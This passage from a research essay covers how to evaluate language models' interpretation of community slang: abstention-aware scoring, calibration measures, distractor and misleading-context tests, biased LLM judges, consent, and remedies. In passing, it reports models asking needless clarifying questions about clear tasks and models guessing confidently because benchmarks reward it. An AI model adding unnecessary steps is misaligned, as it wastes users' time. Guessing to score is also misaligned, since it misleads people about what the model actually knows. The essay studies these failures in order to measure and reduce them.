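Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

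q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive, and answering is worthwhile, only if q is greater than the threshold t. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3.) The table compares three ways of handling 100 lines.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 − 90 = −20 |
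| Answer when confident | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 − 18 = 36 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The first policy produces the most correct readings but the worst score. That ranking depends on the threshold, t. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the three policies score 40, 48 and 0. If t is 0, they score 70, 54 and 0. Researchers should therefore report scores at several thresholds, including one that suits the intended use. Someone decoding a friend's joke can tolerate more errors than someone deciding whether to report a threat.

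Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover context outside the prompt. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobiles. For community speech, researchers could account for this context by replacing q in the formula with s, the share of insiders who chose the model's reading. A reading that 60% of insiders share would then score (0.60 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.6, so a model would do better to abstain than to present that reading as the only one.

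Clarifying questions need their own scoring rule. A researcher could answer the model's question from the notes on the line, score the final reading and subtract a small penalty, such as 0.1 points. Without the penalty, a model could ask about every line without losing points. If a correct reading earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a well-calibrated model with 60% confidence in its reading has an expected score of −0.6 if it answers immediately. If learning who is speaking would raise its confidence to 95%, asking first has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

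### Separate scores and margins of error

Researchers should report accuracy, ECE, AUROC and coverage separately for each community and each version, because pooled figures can hide overconfidence on a small group. If a model does equally well on two communities' paraphrases but much worse on one community's original lines, the subject matter is unlikely to explain the gap. Researchers could also adjust for difficulty, as in the study of African languages.

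Small samples make the abstention score very imprecise because each wrong answer counts so heavily. With 100 independent lines, the score of −20 has a 95% margin of error of about 36 points. That is too wide to show that answering everything is worse than always abstaining, which would take roughly 320 lines. The confident model's score of 36 has a margin of about 19 points, and with 54 correct answers out of 60, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

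Using the same lines in every version makes comparisons more precise. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) used *McNemar's test* in *When Confidence Fails* to compare models on the same 500 medical questions. The test counts only the items on which two results differ. Suppose adding context corrects 30 of 100 readings and makes 12 correct ones wrong. The test compares 30 with 12 and leaves out the other 58 lines. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

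They also corrected for making many comparisons, since some differences will look significant by chance. An evaluation with several communities, models and measures needs this correction too. Ten lines that use the same slang word or come from the same speaker provide less information than ten unrelated lines, so they should be treated as a group when margins of error are calculated.

### Adding relevant and irrelevant text

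A model that recognises missing context should become more confident in the right reading when it receives that context. The model's confidence in its own answer can miss this change:

| Added text | Probability of hair | Probability of room | Confidence in the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| A hairdresser is speaking to a client | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The last column doesn't change, even though the context has corrected the reading. Researchers should therefore also track the probability of the insiders' reading, which rises from 10% to 90%. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure for factual questions, the log probability of the right answer with a passage minus the log probability without it. Here the gain would be log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. It would be zero if the added text made no difference.

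Confidence could also rise simply because the prompt is longer. As a control, researchers would add irrelevant text about as long as the useful context, such as a note about the weather. This text should not raise the probability of the right reading or the model's confidence in its answer.

Some models fail this check on factual questions. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage containing the answer, then added two irrelevant passages. Average stated confidence rose, while AUROC fell by 8.6% for one model and 15.7% for the other. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found a related effect with partly finished reasoning. On average, models gave the same reasoning higher confidence when unrelated conditions surrounded it than when it followed the problem alone.

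Another useful test is to give the model a misleading passage. In the *LLM Microscope* experiments, Llama 3 8B answered 71% of trivia questions correctly without a passage, 89% with a correct one and 36% with one that a language model had altered to support a wrong answer. Across four small models, stated confidence was higher with the correct passage than with the altered one in only about 20% of cases. Ties counted as failures, so this doesn't mean that confidence was usually higher with the altered passage. A measure based on the models' internal activity ranked the correct passage above the altered one in 79% of cases.

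A second context can be true and still change what a slang word means. Researchers could also present the kitchen line as a dinner guest's remark to a host, where "kitchen" would mean the room. A model that answers "hair" in both settings may have learned the slang but is not using the context.

### Slang the model has already seen

*Slang Context-based Inference Enhancement via Greedy Search-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can easily interpret slang from datasets used in their training, but its own test uses highly rated entries from Urban Dictionary, which has been public for years.

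They also had GPT-4o remove mismatched entries, standardise the definitions and rewrite the examples as dialogues, then tested it alongside other models. That could favour slang GPT-4o already understood. A new prompting method roughly doubled word overlap with the reference definitions, from 0.235 to 0.500, but similarity in meaning rose only from 0.696 to 0.704, so it is unclear how much the readings improved.

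Testing a model on new, unpublished lines reduces the risk that it has memorised them. Researchers could keep some of these lines private, replace them regularly and compare the model's scores on them with its scores on older public lines. A lower score on the new lines might mean that the model had memorised the old ones. But the new lines might just be harder, so the comparison should include paraphrases of them.

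The lines should also come from natural speech, and insiders should write the Standard English versions, because artificial dialect usually leaves out slang and local meanings.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Marking thousands of free-text readings by hand is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. But a judge that lacks the hair sense of *kitchen* may mark "the room is untidy" as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the risk is greater when the judge and the tested model are from the same family, because they often share training data and gaps in knowledge.

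Model judges are particularly weak on cultural knowledge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Watts and colleagues, in which model judges agreed less with people when answers contained culturally specific nuances.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator on 1,238 responses. On one measure, the human's average score was 0.054 and Gemini's was 0.574. Weighted kappa was only 0.11, but 87.5% of the paired scores were within one point of each other, so reporting only that percentage would hide the disagreement. On another measure kappa was 0.83, so a judge that is reliable for one quality may be unreliable for another. The study used a single annotator, so some of the difference could reflect that person's strictness.

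Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model judges agreed with one another on about 90% of decisions, but judge decisions matched human annotations only 84% of the time.

A judge given the insiders' readings could compare two explanations without knowing the slang. Insiders should still score a random sample from each community without seeing the judge's scores. *JuICE* (2026) has people mark the exact words that contain a cultural or linguistic error. The same method could show whether a judge gave a low score for the right reason.

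### Consent and privacy

People who post publicly may not want their posts used to test AI. Removing their names may not protect them, because anyone can search for the exact wording. The risks are greater when a post mentions sexuality, crime or a death in the neighbourhood.

Asking people to contribute their own lines would be safer. It also gives researchers the intended meaning, as when Twitter users explained their own sarcastic tweets for *iSarcasm*. Contributors should know which companies' models will process their words and whether the researchers will publish them. They should be able to withdraw a line, though researchers can't recall copies others have already downloaded. A line may mention someone who never agreed to take part, so contributors would need to change names and other identifying details.

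Recruiting people this way can make the test less accurate, because volunteers may be more open, more educated or more comfortable with researchers than other members of their community. In Chicago, the people who wrote the posts didn't reply when researchers tried to contact them, so a test limited to willing contributors might leave out the people whose speech outsiders most often misread.

Publishing explanations can also harm a whole group. Vulnerable people sometimes use coded language to protect themselves, and a public list of meanings would help the people they are hiding from. Community members should have a say in which lines stay private. Keeping lines private would also make them less likely to enter training data, but it would make the results harder for other researchers to check. One compromise is to publish harmless examples and let outside researchers submit models for testing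 on the private lines.

### Comparing remedies

Running the same test before and after a change would show what a remedy fixes and what it makes worse.

| Remedy | Expected improvement | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary or search | More accurate readings of unfamiliar words | Fewer abstentions on lines that remain ambiguous |
| Clarifying questions | More accurate readings of lines that depend on the speaker | Unnecessary questions about clear lines |
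| Recalibration | Lower ECE | Lower coverage if the threshold stays the same |

Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) provide the best evidence on glossaries in *From Utterances to Networks*. They tested four small open models on 1,333 comments from 23 Reddit forums whose moderators maintain lists of slang, and included the preceding comments. When also given one term and its definition, the models got F1 scores of 84 to 93 out of 100 for identifying whether the comment used the term in that sense. When given a full glossary and asked to find all the slang, they scored 63 to 84.

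A model with a glossary therefore still has to interpret the line. In a forum about *A Song of Ice and Fire*, "book!" before a name refers to the character as written in the books, but "excited for this book!" uses the word in its ordinary sense. Wang and colleagues didn't test the models without definitions, so their results don't show how much the glossaries helped. The four-version test would show this and whether a glossary leads models to treat ordinary words as slang.

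Search can make models answer when they should not. Xie and colleagues gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable.

| Kind of question | Answerable questions right, without search → with search | Unanswerable questions declined, without search → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premises | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing context | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |

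The published overall abstention rate fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, but one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the fall. Its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight models' average fell by only about 2.5 points. On questions with missing context, the average for those eight fell by about 4 points, from an already low 27%.

Whether a model abstains also depends on what its search finds. For unanswerable questions, models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant evidence seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when it all indicated that there was none. A glossary could therefore include warnings, such as a note that *kitchen* can mean hair but usually means a room, so the reader should check who is speaking. Telling models that they can abstain may also help. With six models that had search, this raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2%,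 while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%.

### Measuring clarifying questions

A model that asks a question has to ask about the right thing. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, which tests this by removing important details from questions. A second model plays the user and reveals a detail only if the tested model asks for it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of these questions correctly, but only 12.4% of its final answers came after it had obtained all the missing details. It must often have guessed what was missing. A slang test that measured only accuracy would similarly reward a model for assuming the most common kind of speaker.

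Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to ask about the missing details. Its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the share of final answers that followed a complete set of questions rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. However, the same Qwen3 model provided the training rewards, played the user and marked the answers, though checks with other judges supported the final marks. In a slang test, a model playing the user would need the insiders' notes to reply correctly.

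The trained model also asked more questions about clear tasks. On a separate set of instructions, the share of clear tasks it handled without asking fell from 100% to 62.5%. The published percentages suggest that there were only eight clear tasks, so the drop may come from just three tasks.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that with prompting alone, models asked about everything or asked questions too vague to be useful. Its training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. For the kitchen line, "Who said this?" would earn a larger reward than "Can you tell me more?" if only the first question led the user to supply the deciding fact.

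A high rate of asking can also be misleading. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how well they separated vague instructions from clear ones. Extra questions take up the user's time. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions. Its trained model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1.

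### What recalibration can change

As with the African languages, ordinary recalibration wouldn't show which lines a model had misread, but further training might. *NOVA* fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples that taught them to judge whether each passage was useful before stating a confidence. It reports that ECE improved by 10.9% on data like the training set and by 8.0% on other data. The irrelevant-text check would show whether similar training works for slang.

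Developers can also train a model to follow the threshold in the scoring rule. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of an earlier attempt to the way the training method adjusted rewards. The method sampled several answers to each question and divided their rewards by the spread within the group. If three answers were right and one was wrong, the wrong one received the same adjusted reward of −1.73 whether the original penalty was 1 point or 9. Training therefore did little to make the model more cautious at higher thresholds.

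Their new method removes that division and limits the largest penalties. On eight sets of mathematics, science and factual questions, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased a small Qwen3 model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

Another remedy is to make an answer less specific until it is reliable. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a way to do this with a statistical guarantee of accuracy. A model unsure about the kitchen line could report only that the speaker finds something untidy. That is correct in both settings, but it wouldn't tell the listener whether to clean the room or book a haircut. A test of this remedy therefore has to measure how informative the readings are, as well as how often they are right.
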